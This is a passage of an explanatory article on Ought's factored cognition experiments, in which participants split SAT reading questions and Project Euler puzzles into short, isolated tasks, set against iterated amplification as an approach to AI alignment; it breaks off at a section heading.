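# Ought's factored cognition experiments and what they show about splitting research into short tasks

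## What Ought wanted to find out

Factored cognition means solving a hard thinking task by breaking it into small parts and giving each part to someone who does not see the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, wanted to know under what conditions people who each have minimal context can do complex thinking together. It ran four series of experiments between 2018 and 2020, in which participants answered reading questions, worked on programming puzzles and judged claims about music and film reviews. Each participant had only a few minutes, or a few hundred characters of text, to work with.

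Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought after working as a researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab. In May 2018 Ought received $525,000 from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, it made the grant partly because it trusted the judgement of Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose training scheme had inspired the project. Christiano also advised Open Philanthropy, gave Ought his own money and sat on its board, so his enthusiasm and Open Philanthropy's are not independent.

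The team was small and relied on contractors. Ben Goldhaber led the programming experiments, and Zak Miller rebuilt the software for the reading experiments. William Saunders and Jungwon Byun joined in 2019 and carried out the last series with Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans and Stuhlmüller (Ought, 2020). By July 2018 Ought had run only informal tests with one user at a time. It planned a first trial with about five people to get evidence, with little effort, on how much harder the work becomes when the parts are truly isolated than when one person does the whole breakdown.

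### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

Ought's project page *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer. She can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but she cannot learn an unfamiliar branch of physics well enough to describe a field theory in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. She may, however, delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who are as able and motivated as she is. Each copy also has only 15 minutes of its own time, but it runs so fast that she gets its answer at once. If every copy gets 100 assistants too, the second layer has 10,000 assistants and the third has a million. Ought wanted to know what such a structure could do, and what it could not do however many layers it had.

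No participant works on anything for more than 15 minutes, so none of them can learn the physics in the usual way. The questions, notes and answers they pass to each other must contain whatever understanding the final answer needs.

Ought's software for these experiments gave each participant a workspace, which was a single screen with a question, room for notes, and the answers to any sub-questions. The participant could answer the question, add to the notes, or write a sub-question, which opened a new workspace for somebody else. A book is too long to paste into a question, so participants could also include a pointer, which the next person could open if they needed the text.

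Self-contained sub-tasks, which a person can do without knowing the larger task they serve, suit this arrangement best. In Ought's example, a self-contained part of a hard physics problem is one that somebody could solve without having seen the problem or even knowing that it was about physics. Ordinary division of labour is less strict. The engineers who design an electric car's battery may know little about its steering, but they know that they are building a car, and they can use that knowledge when their instructions leave something out.

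### A strong hypothesis and a weaker one

A draft write-up from Ought stated a strong form of the factored cognition hypothesis, that people can split any cognitive task into ten-minute pieces. The published version is weaker and drops both "any" and the ten-minute figure. It describes research into whether people can solve complex cognitive tasks by splitting them recursively into self-contained, interpretable sub-tasks, each easier than the original. "Recursively" means that a piece that is still too large gets split again. Ought called even the published wording loose.

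The strong form says that every task can be split in some workable way. This is hard to test because an experiment shows only whether particular people found such a split in the time they had. If they succeed, we know one exists for that task, but if they fail, one may still exist that they missed. The weaker form can still hold after many failures, which makes it easier to defend but less informative.

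Stuhlmüller stayed close to the strong form in a presentation he gave to several AI safety groups in spring 2018 (Ought dates it to May). He asked whether factored cognition could match a single person working over time "for essentially all important tasks". If so, he asked whether large enough trees of small workspaces would also do at least as well as every other systematic approach to solving problems.

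He also narrowed down where a failure could come from. Workspaces that exchange questions and answers can carry out any algorithm, he argued, because the participants can act out an interpreter for a programming language. Ought's research engineer Derek Elkins later built something of the kind. As Ought (2018) described it, he implemented an evaluator for the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language in which one can express any computation, entirely through question-answering. Once a person had worked through two small expressions, the software could evaluate every further expression by reusing the recorded steps. So when a group fails on a problem that has a solution, the framework's inability to run the right procedure is not the explanation. The people in it, working in short stints, could not come up with the procedure. (Or they had one that needed far more steps than anyone could carry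 out, a cost that Stuhlmüller was willing to accept for reasons that the next part explains.)

He expected particular trouble with problems that people solve by learning concepts over a long period. For example, someone who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has built up habits and shortcuts from the earlier exercises that she could not easily list. A series of workers with 15 minutes each would have to put all of that into writing. Ought planned to use such exercises as challenge problems, along with puzzles whose answers tend to come to people the next morning while they are doing something else, because these were likely to strain the method.

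### Why an alignment group cared

AI alignment is the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. This is difficult partly because developers train a system on examples of good work or on ratings of its output, and for some tasks nobody can supply either. For example, it is hard to judge quickly which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called iterated amplification to get around this problem. A human $H$ receives a question, writes sub-questions, passes them to copies of a model $X$, and combines the replies into an answer. For the transit designs, the sub-questions might compare their costs, usefulness and risks. $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ denotes this team of one human and several copies of the model. The researchers then train $X$ to give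 the team's answer on its own, and use the improved $X$ in the next team.

At first $X$ replies at random and the human, $H$, does all the work. Once $X$ has learned to copy her simplest answers, she can use those to build slightly harder ones, which $X$ then learns too, and the range of questions keeps widening. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of $H$ in a single step, without running a tree of questions. This is why Stuhlmüller could accept trees that would take an absurd amount of work, since he never meant anyone to carry them out in full.

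The approach is attractive for safety because the human contributions are short and visible, so other people can check them. Developers can also collect far more samples of what a person does in ten minutes than of what she does in ten years. Stuhlmüller argued that a bad outcome would have to result from a sequence of steps that humans had endorsed, which he considered a better starting point than the usual methods, though far from a guarantee. He later added that the trained model reproduces only the tree's answers, not its individual steps, so developers would still have to verify that it does the same kind of thinking.

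All of this assumes that the work can be split. Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies of $X$ to do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since ten agents that together perform 10% better than a single agent already provide a useful training signal. The copies can also work one after another if the task does not allow them to work in parallel. Such a small gain is less useful to a group of people dividing up a task, because they have to put in all the hours themselves.

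"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" describes experiments that trained models on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network. A hand-coded program split up the problems in place of a human, so the results don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks, a limit stated in the paper. Ought took up that question with human participants in every role, because it thought the machine learning systems of the time could not yet do open-ended reasoning.

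### What separates this from crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing projects, such as those that pay people online to label images, usually have an organiser who understands the whole job and divides it into small tasks beforehand. In Ought's factored cognition experiments, the participants had to work out how to divide the problem themselves, under the same limits as everyone else. If an organiser who understood the whole problem had divided it for them, that person might have done the hardest part of the thinking, and the experiment would have shown only that people can follow good instructions.

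The other difference is that participants in factored cognition may not build up expertise in the task at hand. On an ordinary crowdsourced project, a volunteer may spend months getting to know the subject, and such volunteers can end up doing much of the valuable work. Participants could still become experts at splitting tasks, and Ought came to want a mostly persistent group who could get better at this from one session to the next.

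### Sequences and trees, producing and judging

Ought tried two ways of dividing work. In its Relay software, people worked in sequence, each spending ten minutes on a problem before leaving notes and code for the next person. In Mosaic, the work formed a tree. The person with the main question wrote sub-questions, and other people answered these or split them further, then passed their answers back up. Ought had built Mosaic around a particular hypothesis about how to organise distributed thinking, and wanted to use Relay to see what strategies people would invent when they weren't forced into that structure.

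Workers in a sequence lack different context from workers in a tree. A newcomer in a sequence may read the original problem and everything her predecessors wrote, so she lacks only what they didn't write down and what she has no time to read. Sub-tasks in a sequence therefore don't need to be self-contained, although a ten-minute limit gives people a good reason to make them so. A worker in a tree sees only her own question and the notes and pointers that came with it, so whoever wrote the question had to foresee what she would need. Results from a sequence therefore provide rather little evidence about isolation as strict as that of a tree.

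The experiments also differed in the kind of work participants divided. Until early 2019, Ought studied factored generation, in which people split up the work of producing an answer. In March 2019 it switched to factored evaluation, in which they split up the work of judging somebody else's answers or arguments. In an example from Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), a participant in generation has to list all the nouns in a sentence, while a participant in evaluation has to say whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to "What are the nouns?"

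Ought gave several reasons for the switch. If experts can already produce good answers, there is little point in laboriously rebuilding those answers from small parts. Generation had also turned out to need extremely large trees for any task of interesting complexity. In machine learning, a demonstration shows a model only what good behaviour looks like. A model that cannot copy it exactly also needs a measure of which imperfect attempts are better than others, and a judge's verdict provides one.

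Ought also argued that checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. This argument is weaker for the experiments that followed, because a completed Sudoku contains everything a checker needs, whereas Ought's judges had to assess answers about texts they were not allowed to read in full. They relied on quotations and on what other people chose to show them. In the last series, each judge saw only one step of an argument. Ought (2020) contrasted this with debate, a related proposal for supervising AI systems, in which the judge usually sees the whole exchange before picking a winner.

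### Limits on purpose

Ought deliberately stopped judges from reading a whole film review to find out what the reviewer thought, though this would have taken only a few minutes. A judge could see a few hundred characters, while an expert had the whole text. This gap stood in for a larger one that nobody could yet study directly, between a human supervisor and a system that knows things it could not explain to her in a reasonable time. Ought set time limits for a similar reason. When no one spends more than a few minutes on a workspace, no one can build up a private understanding of the problem over hours, so whatever moves the group towards an answer has to appear in the written record.

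The limits were thus a stress test of a hypothesis, and Ought never recommended them as a way to run a team. As it learned, Ought moved from time limits towards limits on the number of characters a workspace could take in or send out. It described its 2018 work as "exploratory experiments", meant to improve its software, strategies and choice of questions, not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

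## Reading-comprehension questions answered in 90-second pieces

In late 2018 Ought held seven online sessions, about one a week, in Mosaic, its software for tree-shaped work. Each lasted an hour and had 7 to 10 participants from the AI developer OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment) and similar organisations. Ought counted about 50 hours of participant time in these sessions and about another 50 in Relay, where people took ten-minute turns at programming puzzles. The Mosaic total includes time spent discussing feedback and strategies as well as answering questions.

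In six of the seven sessions, the questions came from the reading section of the SAT, an admissions test for American universities. The section has 52 multiple-choice questions with four options each, on passages of 500 to 750 words, according to the Illinois State Board of Education's *2017-18 SAT Test Day Schedule*. The answers are easy to check, and the passage contains nearly everything a reader needs. This suited Ought's modest first aim, which was for groups to reliably solve "simple" problems in small pieces. In every session except the last, participants had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace.

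### How one question becomes a tree

Suppose the passage comes from a novel, and the question is why the narrator leaves a dinner early. The first participant opens a workspace with the question, its four possible answers, an empty scratchpad and a pointer to the passage. At 250 words a minute, she could read about 375 words in 90 seconds, half to three-quarters of the passage, with no time left to write. So she skims, finds two paragraphs that look relevant, and writes the sub-question "What upsets the narrator here?" She attaches the paragraphs by putting them in square brackets, since Mosaic turned any bracketed text into a pointer.

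Mosaic gives the sub-question to another participant, who can open the two paragraphs but sees neither the main question nor the four options. Suppose he replies that an uncle made a joke about her late father. If the paragraphs also mention that she has a train to catch, he will probably leave this out, because he doesn't know that one of the options is about a train. This is a small example of lost context, because he had information that the next person needed but didn't pass it on.

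The answer then goes back to the main workspace. In the design Ought had presented that spring, participants choose the next action based only on what is on the screen, with no memory of earlier steps, so the notes in the scratchpad have to make sense to someone who hasn't seen the earlier work. Whoever opens the main workspace next can choose an option or ask another question, such as whether the narrator had meant to leave before the joke.

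Each workspace also has a time budget, which a participant can use herself or share with sub-questions. If the main question started with ten minutes, she might work for 90 seconds, give three minutes to each of two sub-questions, and leave two and a half for combining the answers. She has to divide the time before anyone has read the relevant paragraphs properly. If she gives a sub-question too little, its answer may come back incomplete or not at all.

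According to the documentation for Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line prototype of the same idea, a participant can pass an answer on before it exists. If the answer never comes, someone further along may have to multiply seven by "I can't answer that question". Badly worded questions also create extra work, because the person who asked may notice the problem only after others have built a large tree of sub-questions beneath hers. Somebody must then work out which parts of that tree are still useful. Patchwork had no budgets yet, but Ought saw that they could also stop the splitting from going on for ever, if every sub-question got strictly less time than its parent.

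In the second Mosaic session, participants worked on five SAT questions, producing one tree for each. They also discussed strategy and problems in a chat during the session.

### What the splitting cost

Reading-comprehension questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when participants split them up, according to Ought. Since a session lasted an hour, participants solved few of the problems they attempted.

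The overhead multiplier is the total person-time spent on the split-up work divided by the time one competent person needs alone. Taken at face value, Ought's figures imply a multiplier between 6 (one hour against ten minutes) and 24 (two hours against five minutes). If the questions that were quick for one person were also quick for the group, the multiplier is about 12 for both the quickest and the slowest questions. However, Ought did not specify whether it meant hours on the clock or participants' hours added together. If it meant clock hours, the multiplier also depends on how many people worked on each question.

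| Meaning of "1–2 hours" | Person-time per question | Overhead multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | 1–2 hours | 6–24 |
| Clock hours, with 7–10 people spread evenly over five questions | 1.4–4 hours | 8–48 |
| Clock hours, with 7–10 people all on one question | 7–20 hours | 42–240 |

The wording could mean clock time or person-time. The complaint that an hour was too short suggests clock time, but Ought also said participants could probably have solved many or all of the problems with more "total time", which suggests person-time. The scheduler spread work evenly across the main questions, so the last row is the least likely for a session like the second one.

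The solo figure is uncertain too, because Ought reported no timings of people working alone. SAT candidates had 65 minutes for 52 questions, or 75 seconds each. That average understates how long a single question would take on its own, because candidates read each passage once and then answer about ten questions on it. Someone given only one question would need two or three minutes to read the passage at 250 words a minute, and perhaps another minute to answer. If the solo time is about four minutes, one to two person-hours is 15 to 30 times as long. Ought may have picked harder questions than average, or allowed for more careful work than SAT candidates do. All of these numbers are estimates, but splitting the work probably multiplied the person-hours needed by something like ten or more.

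Ought attributed the difference to overhead without breaking it down further, but some of that overhead follows from the set-up. Each new participant has to read a question, work out what the asker wants, find the relevant place in the text, and write an answer that a stranger can use. A person working alone does the reading once and writes down almost nothing. Adding people doesn't remove the waiting, because whoever answers a parent question needs the answers to its sub-questions first. A chain of three workspaces, each using its full 90 seconds, takes four and a half minutes, close to the time one person needs for the whole question.

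The amount of work involved also affects how well these sessions tested isolation. An hour of work in 90-second pieces fills 40 workspaces. With 7 to 10 people in a session, each would have seen an average of four to six workspaces from the same tree. Ought's list of what the scheduler did includes no rule to keep people away from a tree they had already worked on. Someone who had read about the uncle's joke could recognise the story from the next paragraph, and the chat was another way to pick up context. True isolation might therefore have required more work than these sessions suggest.

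### Handing out the work

Mosaic could not at first distribute work among several users, so Ought (2018) planned for a human manager to do it, which turned out to be harder than expected. Ought did not describe what went wrong, but the pace alone would make the job difficult. When 7 to 10 people work in 90-second stints, someone finishes every 9 to 13 seconds. The manager then has to find a workspace that nobody else has open and whose sub-questions all have answers, without letting any of the main questions fall behind.

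Zak Miller's scheduler did all this automatically, and Ought credited it with making the multi-user sessions possible. Ought eventually wanted participants to make these decisions through the question-answering system, by answering questions such as which workspace user 312 should see next. That would let the group use judgement in setting its priorities, for instance by dropping a line of enquiry that looked hopeless. But coordination would take more time, since people would use some of their short stints to decide who should do what.

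### Counting characters instead of seconds

The 90-second limit forced participants to split the work, but Ought came to think that the "frantic action" it caused might make the problems harder than necessary. The limit covers reading, thinking and typing, so a participant who needs a minute to understand a question has only half a minute to respond. She may then write a vague sub-question, and the participants who get it have to use their own time guessing what she meant.

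Ought therefore favoured limits on characters, for example 400 characters in and 400 out per workspace. A participant can then think for as long as she likes, and the limit restricts only what she reads and what she passes on. Four hundred characters is about 65 words, or roughly a tenth of an SAT passage of the time, so nobody could get through the passage in one workspace however slowly they worked. (The present SAT would be a weaker test. Its passages have only 25 to 150 words, as Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues (2026), in *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?*, explain, so some would fit into a single workspace whole.)

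This change lets a participant with unlimited time build up a private understanding of her piece, which short time limits were supposed to prevent, although she can pass on only a few sentences of it. The right message length was also an open question. In its spring presentation, Ought had argued that short messages make the work easier to automate and reduce one class of security risk, but it expected the best limit to be at least slightly longer than the one or two sentences in its examples.

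Only the last of the seven sessions had no time limits, and Ought reported no comparison between that session's results and the others'. The case for character limits was therefore based on participants' experience of the sessions rather than on any measured gain in accuracy or speed.

### The same people, with the same habits

Ought had preferred a persistent group since its early internal trials. Participants have to learn how much background a sub-question needs and what sort of answer will help someone else, and they can improve on a strategy only if they return the next week to try it again. Over several sessions the group built a shared document of strategies, and the participants' feedback led to almost all of the improvements to Mosaic.

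The participants were volunteers who already knew the research behind the experiments. Stuhlmüller later explained that he had kept the group small and select because it is easy to do "busywork" that reveals nothing about the question of interest. He wanted good feedback on the set-up, which was changing a lot from week to week, and he thought that scaling up before then would have been a mistake. This was a sensible way to develop a method, but it limits what we can infer from the results about other groups. People who work on AI alignment and understand why they must not see the whole problem are probably better at writing self-contained questions than most other volunteers. Because the set-up kept changing, the seven sessions also can't be treated as repetitions of one experiment.

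Even this group had trouble agreeing on norms. For example, a participant with time left in her budget could keep working or hand the time back. If some people hand back time whenever they get stuck and others always use it up, the person who assigned the question can't tell whether a quick answer means the question was easy or someone gave up, and can't plan how much time to give out next. Participants proposed rules for such cases, but Ought reported that the group did not yet consistently endorse or follow them.

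Ought had more success with removing rules. At first it asked participants to hold back, for instance by not using all their time or not opening too many pointers. It then dropped these requests and let people do anything the Mosaic software allowed. This made taking part simpler, and the results depended less on each person's self-restraint.

### Skipping the easy branches

If a ten-minute question takes hours, a one-hour session will rarely finish a tree of sub-questions. Ought therefore added oracles, participants with full background information and no time limit. An oracle answers the sub-questions least useful for testing whether splitting works and leaves the others to the restricted participants. In the dinner example, an oracle could supply the guest list so the group could spend its hour on the narrator's motives.

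Oracles save time, but someone has to judge in advance which branches a group could have handled. If that judgement is wrong, the tree succeeds with help the group could not have given. An oracle's answers are also likely to be better than those several hurried strangers would have put together, so fewer errors travel up the tree. A success with oracles therefore shows that the group could do the remaining parts given good answers to the rest, but not how much work the whole tree would take. Ought later saw that this setup is close to factored evaluation if opponents choose which branches to expand and win when they find one that fails.

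### "Neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard"

Stuhlmüller was hesitant to draw conclusions about factored cognition from the seven sessions, but he wrote in Ought's update that it seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with somewhat more practice and more total time per question. But getting that far had taken repeated work on this one kind of problem, and he thought the experiments had probably not reached the "hard core" of factored cognition.

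His confidence was a prediction. In its summary, Ought reports only that participants solved "a few" questions, and gives no exact number or accuracy rate. With four options per question, a group guessing blindly on five questions would get at least one right about three times in four, so a few correct answers would be weak evidence without a count of the failures. There was also no comparison group of people working alone.

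The questions were also easy in ways that matter for Ought's larger purpose. The participants were fluent readers of English who could understand a paragraph at a glance. In its spring presentation, Ought had argued that a system meant to exceed human ability could not rely on such skills and might have to build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its phrases, which would take far more steps. The SAT passages also did not require anyone to learn a new concept over days or weeks, which Stuhlmüller had expected to cause the most trouble. Ought planned to try questions from more fields next, and to work towards splitting them more finely, in ways that would look more like algorithms for representing concepts and reasoning with them.

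## Programming puzzles handed on every ten minutes

Ought's Relay experiments overlapped with the Mosaic sessions. From September to November 2018, volunteers took ten-minute turns at programming puzzles and could see all the earlier players' notes and code.

### A game played by email

Buck Shlegeris, later a co-author of "Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts", had the idea in 2017 while reading Paul Christiano's writing on amplification, which he thought could make a good game. A game master would email a hard programming problem to the first player, who would have ten minutes to write the email the second player would receive. New players would continue in this way until one solved the problem.

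Shlegeris took his example from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. The cube of 345 is 41063625, and its digits can be rearranged to make two other cubes. The task is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of the digits are cubes. Shlegeris did not know how to solve it and expected to make little progress in ten minutes, but he gave himself a 75% chance of solving it in five hours.

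Shlegeris imagined that the team would keep a stack of tasks at the top of the email. Instead of attempting the problem, the first player might write four tasks. Three would each be to look into one approach and summarise how promising it is, and the fourth would be to read the summaries and pursue the most promising approach. The fourth would also include an instruction to return to the summaries if that approach failed. He compared this to continuation-passing style, a way of programming in which each function receives its data along with instructions for what to do next. A new player could then act on the top task without working out the whole plan.

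He wanted to know how much slower the work would be and how the slowdown would depend on turn length. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns quite a bit easier. He also expected the slowdown to depend on the task. Building the visible part of an app often involves small steps in an obvious order, and he guessed that this would take less than twice as long in ten-minute pieces, or longer if the previous programmer had a very different style. He doubted that any number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French this way without translation tools. Ought used ten-minute turns throughout, so Relay provides no evidence about how the slowdown changes with turn length.

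### Goldhaber's version

Ben Goldhaber replaced the email with a web app containing a code editor and a shared document for notes. The first player saw only the problem. After ten minutes the next player took over the document and the code. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which Project Euler checks automatically. Players didn't have to keep a stack of tasks or follow any other structure.

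All the problems came from Project Euler. One simple problem asks how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. There are about 190 million, so a player has to find a way to count them without listing them, then turn that method into a working program. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) notes that writing and debugging the code can take a strong human a substantial part of the total time. The players therefore had to hand over both an idea and a program, and a newcomer could not assume that the program did what the notes described.

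Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem, and expected the relay to be substantially slower. On a complex problem, a player might need the full ten minutes just to understand the question. Most players could then contribute only if an earlier player had prepared a smaller task.

### Four solved problems out of forty

By December 2018, 98 people had signed up and taken 281 turns on 40 problems, which Ought put at about 47 hours of work. Twenty-five problems had at least five turns, and the players solved four. Goldhaber later gave slightly higher totals of 103 players and 48 hours.

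The average problem received only seven turns, or 70 minutes. One received 41 turns, and the other 39 problems averaged about six. Goldhaber and Owain Evans published times for ten of the problems, including all four that the players solved.

| Problem | Time in Relay | Estimated time alone | Overhead multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings (solved) | 30 minutes | 27 minutes | 1.1 |
| Second solved problem | 40 minutes | 24 minutes | 1.7 |
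| Third solved problem | 70 minutes | 30 minutes | 2.3 |
| Fourth solved problem | 100 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.7 |
| All four solved problems | 240 minutes | 141 minutes | 1.7 |
| Six unsolved problems | no finishing time | within 20–90 minutes each | 3.7 to 7.4 when play stopped |

An overhead multiplier of 1.7 would be a good result for people who had mostly never worked together, but it counts only the chains that finished, and short chains could finish only if splitting the work added little time. If one person can solve a problem in 45 minutes, a chain that has had seven turns has spent 70 minutes on it, or about 1.6 times as long. If the problem takes five times as long in relay, the chain needs 225 minutes, or 23 turns, which is more than three times the average number of turns. Most chains stopped long before that, so a problem with a multiplier of 5 would usually go unsolved and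 be left out of the average multiplier.

Including the six unsolved problems corrects for some of this. Players had already spent 3.7 to 7.4 times the estimated solo time on them without reaching the answer, so the final multipliers would have been higher. If the solo estimates are right, more than half of the ten problems had a multiplier above 3.7. These ten probably still make Relay look better than it was, because players solved four of them but none of the other thirty.

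Dividing all 47 hours by the 141 minutes that one person would have needed for the four solved problems gives a multiplier of 20. That is too high, because it counts the notes and code from 36 unfinished chains as worthless, when some of those chains may have been a turn or two from the answer. The true figure is probably between 1.7 and 20, and the experiment can't narrow it much further.

Ought could have learned more from the same hours by starting fewer problems. A few regulars did much of the work, and since each player spent just ten minutes on a problem, they were spread thinly across all 40. With ten problems, the same 281 turns would have made chains of about 28 players, long enough to finish a 45-minute problem even at a multiplier of 6.

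### How long one person takes

The solo times are estimates, because Ought did not time a control group of people working alone on the same problems. The time it takes to solve puzzles like these varies enormously from person to person.

In *Project Euler problem 191*, Somers (2011) describes solving Prize Strings in seven to ten hours, after tackling well over a hundred other puzzles from the site. He thought that someone with a lot of practice at similar puzzles could probably do it in under an hour, and that others should expect to spend an afternoon or two. The Relay players were slightly slower than the estimate of 27 minutes for one person, but 14 to 20 times as fast as Somers.

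He spent much of his time on an approach that did not work. He tried to count the strings that break the rules, kept counting some twice, and spent about two hours on a related puzzle that turned out to be mostly irrelevant. A new player, with no hours invested in this approach, might have dropped it sooner. Handing a problem on could save time in this way, though Ought did not test this.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" at such problems than the usual way of working. They explained that they wrote "probably" because they had not compared the two rigorously.

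### Prize Strings

Prize Strings is about a school that gives children a prize for good attendance. Each day a child is on time, late or absent. A child who is absent three days in a row, or late more than once, loses the prize. The task is to count the different 30-day records that earn it.

There are $3^{30}$ possible records, about 200 trillion, and a simple program would take weeks to list them. A better program builds the records one day at a time and keeps only counts. Which days may come next depends on whether the child has already been late and how many days in a row the child has just been absent (none, one or two). These make six combinations, so the program updates six counts thirty times. There are 3 winning records after one day, 8 after two, 19 after three and 43 after four.

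Three players solved the puzzle, each quickly building on the last one's work. It is well suited to being handed on because the idea, once found, fits into a sentence or two, and the program is only a few lines long. The problem statement also gives the answer for four days, which is 43, so a new player can run the code and know within seconds whether to trust it.

### A Scoop of Blancmange

Project Euler's *A Scoop of Blancmange* (2009) asks for the area that lies both under a certain curve and inside a circle. Let $g(t)$ be the gap between a number $t$ and whichever whole number lies closest to it. The curve is then a sum of ever smaller zigzags:

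$$y(x) = \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} 2^{-n}\, g(2^n x).$$

The circle has its centre at $(\frac14, \frac12)$ and a radius of $\frac14$. If the curve enters the circle at $x_0$, the area is

$$\int_{x_0}^{1/2} \left( y(x) - \tfrac12 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{16} - \left(x - \tfrac14\right)^2} \right) dx.$$

The formula takes a few minutes to find, but the answer has to be right to eight decimal places. A program has to cut off the infinite sum, locate $x_0$, and divide the area into narrow enough strips. Thirty terms are enough to bring the height of the curve within a billionth of its true value. If the strips are too wide or $x_0$ is slightly off, the last digit can still be wrong.

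After 13 turns the players had an answer that was off by one in the eighth decimal place. Project Euler did not accept it, so Ought counted the problem as unsolved, although the players had clearly understood the mathematics and their answer was close enough for most practical purposes.

The rejection also doesn't show how close the answer was, so the next player can't tell from it whether to add precision or look for a mistake in the geometry. The player who wrote the program might have a good idea which part was least accurate, but a stranger with ten minutes would need to find that in the notes. The problem statement does give the total area under the curve, exactly ½, which helps a newcomer check the code for the curve but not the code for the circle.

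### Forty-one players and one wrong line

The longest chain worked on Project Euler's *Step Numbers*, a puzzle whose goal is to count the pandigital step numbers below $10^{40}$. In a step number, neighbouring digits always differ by one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9.

The solution here also builds the numbers one digit at a time and keeps counts. Let $N(k, d, S)$ be the number of step numbers that have $k$ digits, end in the digit $d$, and contain exactly the digits in the set $S$. The next digit $d'$ must be $d-1$ or $d+1$, so each of these numbers adds one to the count $N(k+1, d', S \cup \{d'\})$. The answer is the sum of the counts in which $S$ contains all ten digits, for every length up to 40. Programs usually store $S$ as a bitmask, a row of ten yes-or-no values that record which digits have appeared, as the worked solution in *Problem 178* does.

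The Relay players made substantial progress, but one line of their code recorded the first digit of each number as not yet seen. In the notation above, $S$ started empty when it should have contained the first digit. The mistake was still there when the 41st player finished, after almost seven hours of total work. Goldhaber and Evans thought that the mistake probably contributed to the failure, and that the program had become too large and complex for anyone to find the bug in ten minutes.

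The bug would also have been hard to notice from the program's output. A number that starts with any digit from 1 to 8 has to pass through that digit again to reach both 0 and 9, so the program would eventually mark the digit as seen. If the rest of the code was right, the program would have missed only the numbers that start with 9 and contain no other 9, and returned a large, believable total that was somewhat too low.

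A small test would have exposed the bug. The only ten-digit pandigital step number is 9876543210, since 0123456789 doesn't count as a ten-digit number, so a correct program returns 1 for ten digits and a program with this bug returns 0. Project Euler provides a test case of this kind for Prize Strings but none for step numbers, so a player would have had to think of one and spend part of a ten-minute turn on it. That can easily look like a poor use of time, particularly to someone who assumes the existing code works.

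A single programmer could have made the same mistake. But she would probably remember which lines she had written in a hurry, and she could spend half an hour looking for the error. Each Relay player first had to learn what the program was supposed to do.

Participants faced obstacles besides bugs. Seven people worked on Empty Chairs, a more mathematical problem, and improved the solution from turn to turn but did not finish it.

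### Ten pages of notes

One player said that Relay felt like returning to a project of his own after dropping it. If he had not written down what he had tried and what to do next, he had to spend time working it out again. On some problems he could follow the solution so far and add to it. On others he opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases he needed all ten minutes to read it and had no time left even to restate the problem for the next person.

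Reading earlier players' notes can quickly use up the time for new work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each player adds notes that take one minute to read, and nobody deletes anything. The second player has nine minutes left for the problem, the third has eight, and the eleventh has none. However many people join, the chain never gets more than 55 minutes of work.

Suppose every fifth player uses the turn to cut the notes back to one minute of reading. The next four players have nine, eight, seven and six minutes for the problem. The fifth player after that cut spends five minutes reading the notes and five cutting them again. Players then work on the problem for 30 of every 50 minutes, for as long as people keep joining.

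The notes for a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence had become so messy that several players, without being told to, used part of the relay to clean them up and write out next steps. One commenter on the results suggested telling every nth player only to organise the notes, since people who expect to write code will otherwise start tidying late, after getting frustrated. The player with the ten-page document replied that participants had written this strategy into at least one of the documents.

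Tidying the notes is also risky, because the person doing it has only just read them and may delete the record of a failed attempt that a later player then repeats. A tactic from the early rounds partly avoids this. Players added labels in square brackets and struck through passages that others could skip, so newcomers could still read them if they needed to. Goldhaber wanted software that would let each player choose what the next one sees first, with the details collapsed as in an outline.

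### Deciding what a sub-task should return

The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step. On one problem about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which he could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

A function that tests whether a whole number is prime is a good example of a self-contained sub-task. It should return true for 97 and false for 91, which is 7 times 13. The person who writes it can check it without knowing why it is needed, and the person who asked for it can use it without reading the code.

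Goldhaber drew similar advice from watching the relays. At first players jumped in, pushed the problem as far as they could and left haphazard notes. He came to think that someone who splits up a problem should first decide what each part has to return to whoever asked for it. This makes each part easier to work on and to combine with the others. On the step-number problem, a player might have asked for a function that takes a first digit and returns the set of digits seen so far. For the digit 9 it should return a set containing 9. Anyone given that function and its description could have found the bug without understanding the rest of the program.

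But players can write such a description only once they understand the problem well enough to see its parts. They also can't always isolate the remaining work. The player with the primality test noted that finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the whole program, so debugging is hard to turn into a small request for a stranger.

Ought listed three strategies that seemed to help. Players could use part of a turn to plan for the next person, for instance by simplifying the notes or restating the problem in easier terms. They could write tests for parts of the solution, or keep a list of tasks and mark which were ready to start and which needed to be more concrete. Ought considered these ideas reasonable but did not think it had learned anything substantial about the best ways to split up problems. It did not compare chains that used a strategy with chains that did not,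 so the evidence for each strategy is what players and organisers noticed.

### Who was playing

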